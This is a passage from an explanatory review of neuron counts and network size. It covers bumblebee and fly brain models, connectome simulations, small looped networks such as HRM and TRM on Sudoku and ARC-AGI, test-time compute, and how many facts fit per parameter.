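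Insects keep similar running totals for other purposes. Ants measure distance by adding up their steps, and bees by adding up how much the scene moves past their eyes. Bumblebees can also learn to tell short flashes of light from long ones, as *Duration discrimination in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris* reports.

### Seeing by moving

In *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task*, two groups of 20 bumblebees learned to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, and after 70 choices they were right at least 92% of the time. MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues (2025), in *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, then built a model of the bee's visual system to find out how the bee's movements help it see.

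The simulated bee flies sideways past the pattern at 10 centimetres a second and takes in five overlapping views. Each view is 75 pixels square and excites 5,625 light receptors. Two more layers reduce the signals to 250 neurons, which pass them on to 50 neurons in the lobula, the third stage of an insect's visual system. Each lobula neuron has five inputs, one for each view. Delays hold back the earlier signals so that all five arrive together, which lets the neuron respond to something like a sloping edge moving across the eye. The network turns 28,125 brightness readings into 50 firing rates.

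The researchers let the lobula neurons learn what to detect by showing the network 50,000 image patches from 100 pictures of flowers and natural scenes, without any reward. Links grew stronger between neurons that were active together, while the lobula neurons learned to inhibit one another, so they came to respond to different features. The researchers then used reward and punishment to train a later stage, which copies the mushroom bodies, the part of a bee's brain that handles much of its learning.

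| How the simulated bee looked at the signs | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Flew past the lower left corner | at least 98% |
| Flew past the lower half | at least 96% |
| Flew three times as fast | 70% |
| Flew past the whole pattern | 60% to 63% |
| Stayed still | 60% |

The simulated bee did badly if it stayed still, and almost as badly if it scanned the whole pattern. To do well, it had to move and look in the right place. The researchers took that place from the flights of real bees, which had learned where to look during training, so the network did not discover it itself.

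With 36 lobula neurons, the model could still learn to tell two human faces apart. With 16 it could distinguish simpler patterns but not faces, and with four it could detect only vertical and horizontal edges. The full model failed on patterns made of four differently arranged parts, which real bees can learn. MaBouDi and colleagues think the model would need longer scans and a working memory to put the parts together.

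In both models, the bee's movement breaks the problem into small pieces that a few neurons can handle one at a time. How many neurons this saves depends on the task and on whether the bee moves in a suitable way. A network with a good routine for telling crosses apart does not necessarily have a general ability to see.

The same doubt applies to other skills that seem to need abstract ideas. Bees can learn whether one shape is above or below another, but Vasas and Chittka cite evidence that they may do so by checking only the bottom of each picture. If the reference shape is there, the other shape must be above it. A bee using this trick can pass the test without learning anything about "above" that would help it elsewhere.

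Long training can also produce a skill that goes little further than the training. Even after two days of practice, bees in the two-step experiment often pushed the blocked red tab before turning to the blue one. Bees do apply number rules to new shapes, and they have used a ball as a step without being trained to do so. But each of these tests stayed close to what the bees had already learned. None showed a bee using what it had learned from cards, for example, to solve a problem with balls.

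### What more neurons might do

If so few neurons can handle a counting task, it is not obvious why any animal needs billions. In *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009), Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argued that part of the extra size adds no computing ability, because large bodies need larger neurons to carry signals over longer distances. Much of the rest repeats circuits that small brains already have. For instance, an eye with more receptors needs more copies of the circuit that detects edges, which gives a sharper picture. More copies also let an animal process more at once, and more neurons can store more memories.

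Chittka and Niven doubted that such additions would lead to new kinds of behaviour. They thought specialised parts and the connections between them might matter more. The counting model supports their view by showing that a seemingly advanced skill can need very little hardware.

But more storage alone can make a new ability possible. A person who speaks a language knows tens of thousands of words, and a memory too small to hold them could not support the language, however well it worked. Size also matters for working memory. Vasas and Chittka note that the capacity of a circuit like their counter depends on its size and on how noisy it is. A larger version could keep a more exact count for longer while working in the same way.

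The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who helped count the 86 billion neurons in the human brain, argues that the number of neurons matters more than the size of the brain. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, which take up much of the extra room. Primate neurons stay nearly the same size in larger brains, so a primate's brain has more neurons than a rodent's brain of equal weight. She considers the human brain an ordinary primate brain on a larger scale, and argues that its advantage comes from the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, and its cortex has only about a third as many as ours.

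Whales are a problem for this argument. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has almost twice as many neurons in its neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, as a person. They used a different counting method from Herculano-Houzel's, so the comparison is uncertain. If it holds, the number of neurons in the cortex cannot by itself explain what people can do, unless pilot whales have abilities that nobody has found yet.

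Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, argues that a brain's architecture, meaning how its parts connect and work together, matters more than its size. He divides vertebrate intelligence into four levels: rodent, primate, human and cetacean (whales and dolphins). He proposes that each level has its own way of sending feedback through the brain to correct errors. On this view, enlarging a rodent brain would not turn it into a primate brain.

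Neurons use energy to run ion channels, the tiny pores that produce their electrical signals. In nine of the ten mammal species studied, the number of channels in a given volume of cortex follows the same rule. Humans, the tenth, have fewer channels than the rule predicts. As part of his case, Wack suggests that this leaves more energy for the long fibres that connect distant parts of the brain.

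The measured difference in channels fits his theory but does not show that people think better because of it. His four levels are a proposal for others to test, and they do not cover insects. It is also hard to separate the effects of architecture and neuron number by comparing species, since both differ between species. To separate them, a biologist would need animals with the same wiring plan but very different numbers of neurons, or the same number of neurons but very different wiring plans.

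### Abilities without a known insect counterpart

Honeybees tell one another the distance and direction of food by dancing, and they learn part of the dance from other bees. But no known insect has anything like human language, in which people can combine words to say almost anything, including things about the distant past or events that never happened. Exact arithmetic with symbols also seems distinctively human, although chimpanzees, parrots and crows can learn to use some number symbols after long training. *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense* links exact arithmetic to language and culture.

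Insects also show no clear equivalent of long-range planning. The bees with the ball worked towards a goal that was minutes away at most. Honeybees store food for the winter, but they could do this through inherited responses to their surroundings, without imagining the winter. People plan decades ahead and revise their plans when circumstances change.

The two-step box experiment comes closest to showing cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it learned from the one before. The bees showed one part of this when they learned from others something they had not discovered alone. But people invented the solution and trained the first bees, and no bee added a third step. Human culture consists of long chains of such additions, which have produced knowledge no one person could work out from scratch, such as how to split the atom.

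A bumblebee would have little opportunity to build such a chain, even if its brain were capable of it. Bridges and colleagues cite a study in which bumblebees spent an average of only about eight days as foragers. In temperate regions, most colonies last a single year, and the young queens that survive the winter may have learned little from experienced workers. People live for decades, spend a long childhood with adults who teach them, and can make and keep tools with their hands. Any of these differences could help explain why people have cumulative culture and bumblebees do not, so we can't learn much from the comparison about how much of the gap is due to the number of neurons.

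People's abilities can differ a lot even when their brains have about the same number of neurons. Some cultures have no symbols for counting, though their members have the same kind of brain as mathematicians. Human brains reached roughly their present size well over 100,000 years ago, but people have been writing for only about 5,000 years.

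## Simulations built from brain wiring diagrams

A computer model can separate the effect of a brain's wiring from the effect of its size, which comparisons between species cannot do. A researcher can simulate an insect's brain from its connectome, then randomly change which neurons connect to each other while keeping the number of neurons and connections the same. Any ability the simulation loses must have depended on the pattern of connections.

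### From slices of brain to a running model

Biologists stain a fly's nervous system with heavy metals, then slice it and image it with an electron microscope (Mineault, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). Software traces the neurons, and people correct its errors by hand, which took 33 person-years for the first complete map of a fly's brain. The finished map is a large table in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*.

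The table leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and how easily each neuron fires. Modellers have to fill these in. Most start with a leaky version of the integrate-and-fire neuron, whose charge slowly drains between inputs.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this kind of unit for every neuron in the fly's brain. Let *v* be a neuron's voltage above its resting level, in millivolts, and *g* the input still acting on it. With time in milliseconds, the model's equations are

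d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − *v*)/20 and d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/5

When a neuron fires, each of its synapses raises the receiving neuron's *g* by 0.275 after a short delay, or lowers it by the same amount if the sender is inhibitory. A neuron fires when *v* reaches 7, then returns to rest and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. According to these equations, a single burst of input raises *v* to about 16% of the initial *g*, so about 160 excitatory synapses must act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire. Most connected pairs of neurons share far fewer synapses, so a neuron usually needs input from many others, or repeated input from a few, to fire.

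### Feeding and grooming

Shiu and colleagues' model has 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The wiring diagram supplied each neuron's partners and the number of synapses between them. Software predicted from microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and the researchers used that prediction to set whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. They assumed that all neurons work alike, stay silent until something stimulates them, and communicate only through chemical synapses.

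They tuned just one number, the effect of a single synapse, so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The tuning partly builds in the model's response to sugar, so the model's other predictions are better tests.

For one test, the researchers bred flies in which light switches on a chosen type of neuron, and did this for 106 types. The model predicted that 11 types would make a fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of those did too. The model found 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false alarm. This is more impressive than its overall accuracy of 95% (101 of 106 types), because guessing "no effect" every time would have been right about 92 types.

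The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, would suppress feeding, though less strongly than neurons that sense bitter tastes. This prediction was new; earlier work had linked Ir94e neurons to an attraction to low salt. In living flies, switching on the Ir94e neurons reduced the response to a weak sugar solution but not to a strong one. Switching on the bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response to both.

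Another test involved grooming, which flies begin when something touches their antennae. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate that neuron, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's signal, so the direct synapse counts alone would have predicted the responses poorly.

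Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions that the researchers could check were correct, or 84% without the test of 106 types. Some of the failures occurred because inhibiting an already silent neuron does nothing, so the model misses cases where a neuron works by quieting another. The results also depend on the assumed effect of glutamate, a common signalling chemical. Shiu and colleagues assumed that it inhibits neurons. When they instead assumed that it excites them, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false-alarm rate in the test of 106 types rose from 1% to 16%.

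### Learning the missing values from a task

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used a computer to find the values missing from the wiring diagram. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The circuits there repeat across the eye, and the researchers assumed that neurons of the same type, though not all neurons, share the same properties. This left 734 unknown values. Without the wiring diagram, there would have been more than a million. They trained 50 versions of the network to estimate motion in video clips, changing those values but not the wiring.

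They then compared the simulated neurons with recordings from 26 earlier studies, none of which they had used in training. Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond to light getting brighter or darker, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified the two families of cells, T4 and T5, that first detect the direction of motion.

Neither the wiring nor training on the task was enough alone to predict the fly's neural activity well. With the real wiring and random values, the network still predicted responses to brightness but did poorly on direction of motion. With training but only a rough map of which cell types connect, it predicted neural activity poorly. Even with both, the same cells were tuned to upward motion in some versions of the network and downward motion in others, although their errors on the task were almost equal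 (5.297 and 5.316). Good performance on the task therefore doesn't prove that a model works the way the fly does.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when a wiring map is most useful. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, hid the connection strengths, and tried to recover each unit's behaviour from the wiring and the task. When the networks had 10% of all possible connections, the correlation between real and recovered responses was 0.85. At 80% it was 0.38, because more unknown strengths allowed more ways to do the task. Sparse wiring makes a network's behaviour easier to work out from its map, which is a separate matter from how capable the network is. A human brain has a much smaller share of its possible connections than a fly's brain does.

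### Giving the model a body

Shiu and colleagues' model ends at the neurons that command movement. The map they used did not include the nerve cord, which carries those commands to the legs and wings. In June 2026, Nature published a map that joins the brain and nerve cord, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*.

In the preprint *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned this map into a network of 172,433 units. They kept Shiu and colleagues' values and put the network in a simulated body. Twenty simulated flies then searched nine arenas for 32 odour sources behind walls.

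| Network controlling the body | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Shuffled partners, same number of connections for each neuron | 18% |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom bodies | 11% |
| None (a random walk at the same speed) | 7% |

A rule written by Minnick and colleagues did most of the steering toward food. It compares the odour on the fly's left and right and calculates the turn. The wiring only supplies a number that sets how strongly the fly approaches or avoids the odour. When the researchers set this number by hand in a test with three sources, flies without mushroom bodies reached all three. Flies with shuffled wiring reached 2.55 on average.

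The network was also more active than a real fly's. About two-thirds of its Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom bodies, kept firing even without an odour. In a living fly, only 5% to 10% respond to any one odour. The model could learn to avoid an odour, but it learned almost as well when the odour was absent during training. The researchers fixed this by reducing one class of synapses to 15% of its original strength, after which training had an effect only when the odour was present.

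Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 known pathways outside the body, and seven fully passed. A signal usually got through if the pathway supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input. One failure was in the escape circuit, where part of the link between two neurons is electrical and so missing from the map. The signal got through once the researchers added that part by hand.

Other researchers train the network to move. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's connectome as the structure of a network and trained the network through rewards to control a simulated body. The network needed less training than networks with other structures, which suggests that the fly's wiring is a useful starting point. But realistic walking in a trained model is weak evidence about the wiring. Minnick and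 colleagues cite a study in which a roundworm's connectome controlled a fly's body through a trained decoder, and the body walked like a fly.

### Company claims and viral videos

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and eats. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the first whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours in a body.

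Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. Eon joined Shiu and colleagues' brain model to Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model and an existing simulated body. A few of the brain model's output neurons control turning, forward movement, grooming and feeding, but separate controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. They call the visual input somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does, and say the work does not prove that structure alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

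Futurism also reported that the underlying brain model predicted the simulated fly's movements with 95% accuracy. That figure matches the test of 106 neuron types, most of which had no effect. The test concerned one movement of the proboscis in living flies and did not measure how closely a virtual fly behaves like a real one.

Mineault looked into a wave of similar videos in September 2026, after the release of a male fly's connectome. The videos showed virtual flies playing video games and controlling a robot. He found that most of the projects whose code he could check did not run the full loop from senses to movement. The creator of a virtual fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said it had trained on a single track and could not play others. In some projects, a flexible trained program on top of the connectome produced most of the behavior.

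### Whether shuffled wiring is a fair comparison

Shiu and colleagues also ran their model with shuffled connection strengths. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring but in only one of 100 shuffled versions. However, they had tuned the model's synapse strength on the real wiring and kept the same value for the shuffled versions. Minnick and colleagues also used that value for their shuffled flies.

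Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, shows why this can be misleading. Suppose the real wiring and a shuffled version are equally good, and each one's score under any given settings is like a separate die roll. If a modeller keeps only the settings under which the real wiring scores 5 or 6, the real wiring will average 5.5 and the shuffled wiring 3.5, a difference that comes entirely from the choice of settings.

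Liu tested claims about three fly circuits, first tuning each wiring separately and then allowing only settings that fit measurements from real flies. Two claims held up every time: separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment improve learning, and the fly's internal compass needs its particular wiring to keep track of direction. The result for a third claim depended on the settings. The real output wiring of the Kenyon cells was 0.09 more accurate than a shuffled version when each had its own best settings, but 0.09 less accurate when the settings had to fit the measurements. When the mix of active cells matched what imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring could not learn at all, which must be a fault in the model because real flies do learn.

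The exact wiring of a network may matter for some properties and not others. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, a 2026 preprint on fly larvae, reports that the number and strength of connections largely determine the network's overall response, while the exact wiring determines where different inputs go.

### The roundworm

A wiring map is not enough to predict behaviour, even for the roundworm, which has only 302 neurons. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* points out that White and colleagues' 1986 map had a large gap in the nerve cord, but missing connections are only part of the problem.

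In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in living worms and recorded how other neurons responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that signals spread differently than models based on anatomy predict. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference comes from chemical signals that travel outside the synapses, which a connectome does not include.

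Models built from wiring diagrams do better when they also use measurements of neural activity. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model that reproduces the activity of a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. Nobody has yet reproduced the full behaviour of the worm *C. elegans* from its wiring alone.

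The worm's map of 302 neurons predicted less than the fly's map of 127,400, but the two were tested differently. Shiu and colleagues chose two well-studied fly circuits that lead from a sense to a movement, and mostly asked whether a neuron would respond. Randi and colleagues tested thousands of pairs of neurons across the worm's head, and also measured the strength and timing of the signals. The fly model might do much worse in such a broad test.

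### Connection counts and larger brains

The shuffled flies are evidence against measuring intelligence by counting connections. Each neuron had as many connections as before, yet the flies reached 18% of the odour sources instead of 95%. Even if unsuitable settings explain part of that gap, two networks with the same counts can behave very differently. These models also provide little evidence about intelligence in general. They mostly reproduce responses that flies are born with, such as extending the proboscis towards sugar, and none has shown anything like the bumblebees' ability to learn a two-step task from one another.

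The results may not carry over to mammals either. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar across individuals and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. A model of a mouse's cortex would therefore need to capture what that mouse had learned, much of which may lie in synapse strengths that a map records only roughly. Lappalainen and colleagues could also reduce their unknown values to 734 because the fly's visual circuits repeat regularly, and other circuits may be less regular.

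A mouse has at least 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, so correcting a complete map of a mouse's brain by hand would take more than 16,000 person-years if each neuron took as long as it did for the fly.

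## Machine-learning experiments with small networks given more steps

Engineers can change an artificial network's size and its number of steps separately. The simplest way to add steps without adding parameters is to reuse the same layers. An ordinary network passes its input through each layer once. A looped network feeds the output of its last layer back into its first and runs the same layers again. Two layers used 21 times have a depth of 42 layers but only two layers' worth of parameters.

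Looping a block of layers *r* times takes less memory than running *r* different blocks once each, but, as *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) points out, it takes as much computation.

### Two small networks that solve puzzles

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a looped network with 27 million parameters, about half as many as a fruit fly has synapses (though a parameter and a synapse are not equivalent). The network has a fast part and a slow part, each with four layers. The fast part runs twice, then the slow part runs once and gives the fast part a new starting point. Each round repeats this sequence twice, and the network takes up to 16 rounds, each continuing from the last. With all 16 rounds, the network has 4 × (2 + 1) × 2 × 16 = 384 layers of depth. During training, the researchers corrected the network's answer after every round.

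The researchers trained a separate network for each of several kinds of puzzle. The Sudokus were so hard that a good solving program needed an average of 22 guesses for each. The mazes were 30 squares by 30, and the network had to find the shortest path. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each network learned from only about 1,000 examples, without first being trained on text. For the Sudokus and the ARC-AGI puzzles, they also added many altered copies, for instance with the digits swapped or the grid rotated.

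In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced the two parts with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Its main versions have 5 to 7 million parameters. TRM keeps a current answer and a set of working notes. In each cycle it updates the notes six times and then updates the answer. A round of three cycles is 42 layers deep, and 16 rounds are 672 layers deep. A network that deep with separate weights for every layer would need about 1.7 billion parameters.

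| Puzzles solved | Parameters | Sudoku | Maze | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, same training data as HRM | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM (best version for each puzzle) | 5 to 7 million | 87.4% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0% | 0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high setting) | undisclosed | 0% | 0% | 34.5% | 3.0% |

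The network in the first row is the fairest comparison with HRM, because it was the same size and trained on the same examples. The two language models at the bottom had no special training on these puzzles, so their scores show that a small network trained for a task can beat a large general-purpose model, but little about how far extra steps can make up for smaller size.

Wang and colleagues compared depth with width more directly, using 3.8 million training Sudokus instead of 1,000. Making an ordinary network deeper improved it until the gains levelled off, while making it wider did not help. HRM's nearly perfect Sudoku scores also came from this larger training set, although the paper's summary mentions them alongside the figure of 1,000 examples.

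TRM did worse with more parameters. When Jolicoeur-Martineau gave it four layers instead of two and halved the number of repeats, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects the larger network overfitted the small training set, but has no theory to explain the result. More steps did not always help either. The score peaked at 42 layers per round and was two or three points lower with 72 or 84.

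### Where HRM's gains came from

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI contest, tested HRM on puzzles that are not available online. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small model, but did not consider the second meaningful progress.

The testers then changed one part at a time. Replacing HRM's fast and slow parts with an ordinary transformer of the same size, inside the same outer loop, lowered the score by only about five percentage points. The number of rounds mattered much more. Going from one round to two added 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the score.

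But most of that benefit came from extra rounds in training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but allowed only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one. So for ARC-AGI, training the network to correct its own answers mainly improved its first answer. Wang and colleagues had also found that extra rounds at test time helped a lot with Sudoku but hardly at all with ARC-AGI, and suggested that ARC-AGI solutions need only a few transformations.

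HRM also learned most of what it needed from the example grids of the tasks it was tested on, though it had not seen the answers to the test grids. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, leaving out 560 other tasks, its score fell only from 41% to 31%.

When HRM answers, it receives only the new grid and an identification code for the task, not the examples. It has to connect the code with the rule it learned in training, so it cannot attempt an unfamiliar ARC-AGI task until someone trains it on that task's examples. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that TRM also depends on this code. Its score dropped from 40% to zero when they gave it a blank or random one.

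Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that TRM's score rose only from 38.25% after the first recursion step to 40.5% at the end. Voting mattered more than the later steps. TRM normally solves 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and gives the most common answer. With a single copy and no vote, it scored 29.25%. The copies run in parallel, so voting adds computation without adding sequential steps.

The 7 million figure is misleading for ARC-AGI because it excludes the codes. TRM learns a separate code of 512 numbers for each altered version of each task. With 960 training tasks and up to 1,000 versions of each, the codes can total 490 million numbers, about 70 times the size of the network. The Sudoku version doesn't need these codes, so its results are better evidence that steps can replace parameters.

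Both networks are narrow in other ways. They give only one answer to each input, even when several would be right, and neither has learned any language. The version of TRM that did best at Sudoku solved no mazes.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merged TRM's answer and notes into one internal state, part of which changes quickly and part slowly. The network can read the whole state while it works, but takes its answer only from the slow part. They trained the network on Sudokus with at most 16 rounds, then changed the number of rounds without changing any parameters.

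| Rounds when answering | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| 8 | 85.1% |
| 16 | 91.2% |
| 32 | 94.8% |
| 64 | 96.7% |

Each doubling removed about 40% of the remaining errors. This is some of the clearest evidence that more time alone can improve a small network's answers, even well beyond the number of rounds used in training. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) links such gains to looping. Looped networks got more Sudoku cells right as the rounds went on, while networks without loops still had more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong.

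Glass and colleagues also fixed a fault in TRM's maze training. A maze can have several shortest paths, but the test accepts only one, and the rotated or reflected copies of mazes used in training sometimes marked another. With correct copies, TRM scored 94.5%, up from the published 85.3%. The network's size and number of steps had not changed, so small differences between such scores are weak evidence about the effect of either.

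Extra rounds help with some puzzles more than others. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, trained a looped network with 13.6 million parameters that solved 59.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Extra rounds at test time helped it most with Sudoku and with arithmetic puzzles that had missing operators, but helped little with mazes and ARC-AGI. Doubling the number of layers from four to eight brought no consistent improvement.

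Their most surprising result came from the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid turn on and off according to a fixed rule. The network had to predict the grid after a given number of turns, which a looped network could do by applying the rule once per turn. But having room for all the steps a task needs doesn't ensure that a network learns them in training. TRM, a looped network, was right only 7% of the time, compared with 8% for a network without loops and 66% for the new network.

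Shakhvalieva and colleagues also tried two general-purpose models from the Qwen family, with 27 and 30 billion parameters, without training them on the puzzles. Neither solved any of the Sudokus, and the better one solved 0.2% of the mazes. Much larger models exist, so the result does not show how the best ones would do.

Far larger models have overtaken the small networks on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize has verified scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and, in July 2026, 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Gemini cost $0.52 per task and HRM cost $1.48, but only HRM's figure included all of the model's training. ARC Prize reports that the winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, about three times TRM's published score. The paper on TRM won that year's first prize for papers, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

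### More attempts or a larger language model

Test-time computation is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. A language model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of thought, revising its answer, or making several attempts and choosing among them.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) measured how far extra computation during answering can make up for a model's smaller size. They gave competition mathematics problems to a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model. The model either revised its answers several times or wrote many answers for another trained model to score. On problems that the small model sometimes solved unaided, this extra computation let it match or beat a model about 14 times larger, with the same total computation for training and answering. The larger model did better on the hardest problems.

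Simple probability helps explain the difference. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, while one that succeeds once in 10,000 has only a 0.6% chance. Extra attempts therefore multiply an ability the model already has, and something has to identify the correct answer. When a model revises its answer, each attempt can build on the one before, but the model still has to detect its errors.

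The result also depends on how many questions the model will answer. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for extra attempts on every question. A small model that runs for longer may therefore cost less than a large one over a few thousand questions but more over a few billion.

Later experiments have given conflicting results on how well extra attempts replace size. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from the same family. The larger model scored 64.3% with an ordinary chain of thought. The smaller one never reached that score, even when several copies worked together and used more computation in total. The paper cautions that storing the models' parameters less precisely to save memory may have harmed the smaller model more. It also cites a 2025 finding by Jin and colleagues that small models with majority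 voting could beat much larger ones.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gains depend on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers, which would explain these differences. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) found that, in a system for ARC-AGI-1, extra attempts late in the process brought diminishing gains. Exploring a wider variety of ideas at the start looked more useful.

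Developers have also built language models that loop, running the same layers more than once. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that a looped model can match an ordinary one with twice as many total parameters. However, each extra pass through the layers helps less than the one before, and the total gain approaches a limit. If that pattern holds, no number of passes would let a very small language model match one a thousand times larger.

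### How many facts fit in a parameter

A Sudoku grid and the rules contain everything needed to find the solution, but no amount of reasoning will reveal a stranger's birthday. A network has to store such facts in its parameters unless it can look them up.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) measured how much factual information language models can store in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*. They trained models on biographies of invented people with random birth dates, home towns, universities and employers, then calculated how much of this information the models could reproduce. The models stored about 2 bits of information per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

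John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a memorisation limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. They then measured how much shorter a description of the strings could be with the model's help. They counted every detail of the data, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts in readable text, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

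English text contains about one bit of information per character, so a book of 500,000 characters contains about 500,000 bits. This gives a rough idea of how much different networks could store.

| | 7 million parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits per parameter | 14 million bits, or 28 books | 2 trillion bits, or 4 million books |
| 3.6 bits per parameter | 25 million bits, or 50 books | 3.6 trillion bits, or 7 million books |

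These are upper limits, since a network also needs parameters for everything else it does. A network the size of TRM could not even store an ordinary language model's vocabulary, because a table of 50,000 tokens with 512 numbers each would take 25.6 million parameters, more than three times as many as TRM has.

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models that run the same parameters repeatedly. Their looped models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many tests. In controlled experiments, looping did not help the models store more facts, but it did help them combine the facts they had, for example to answer a question that takes two facts in a row.

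### Hinton's comparison

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods for training neural networks, told Scott Pelley in a 2023 television interview that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and a person has about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot knows far more. He thought this suggested that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". Digital Scholarship reproduces the exchange.

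A rough calculation supports him, at least for knowledge per connection. Thomas Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) uses results from memory tests to estimate that an adult retains about a billion bits. Spread over 100 trillion synapses, that is 0.00001 bits per synapse, compared with about 2 bits per parameter in Allen-Zhu and Li's models. At that rate, a chatbot with a trillion parameters could hold up to 2,000 times as much as Landauer estimated for an adult.

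Dividing Landauer's total by all the brain's synapses makes the brain look less efficient than it is, because many synapses serve skills he did not measure. He counted what people could show in tests with words, pictures and the like. People also know how to walk, catch a ball and recognise a friend's voice, skills that a text-trained chatbot lacks. But correcting for this would have to change the estimate enormously to close the gap. Even if only one synapse in a hundred stored the sort of knowledge Landauer measured, each of those synapses would hold only 0.001 bits.

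Parameters and synapses are also different kinds of units, so the calculation can show a large difference in stored facts per unit, but not how much of that difference comes from a better learning method.

The amount of training text weakens Hinton's conclusion more. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 80 years would take in about 900 million words, or 1.2 billion tokens. Kimi K2 was trained on more than 10,000 times as much. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to be trained on a fact many times to store it efficiently, whereas people often remember a fact after hearing it once.

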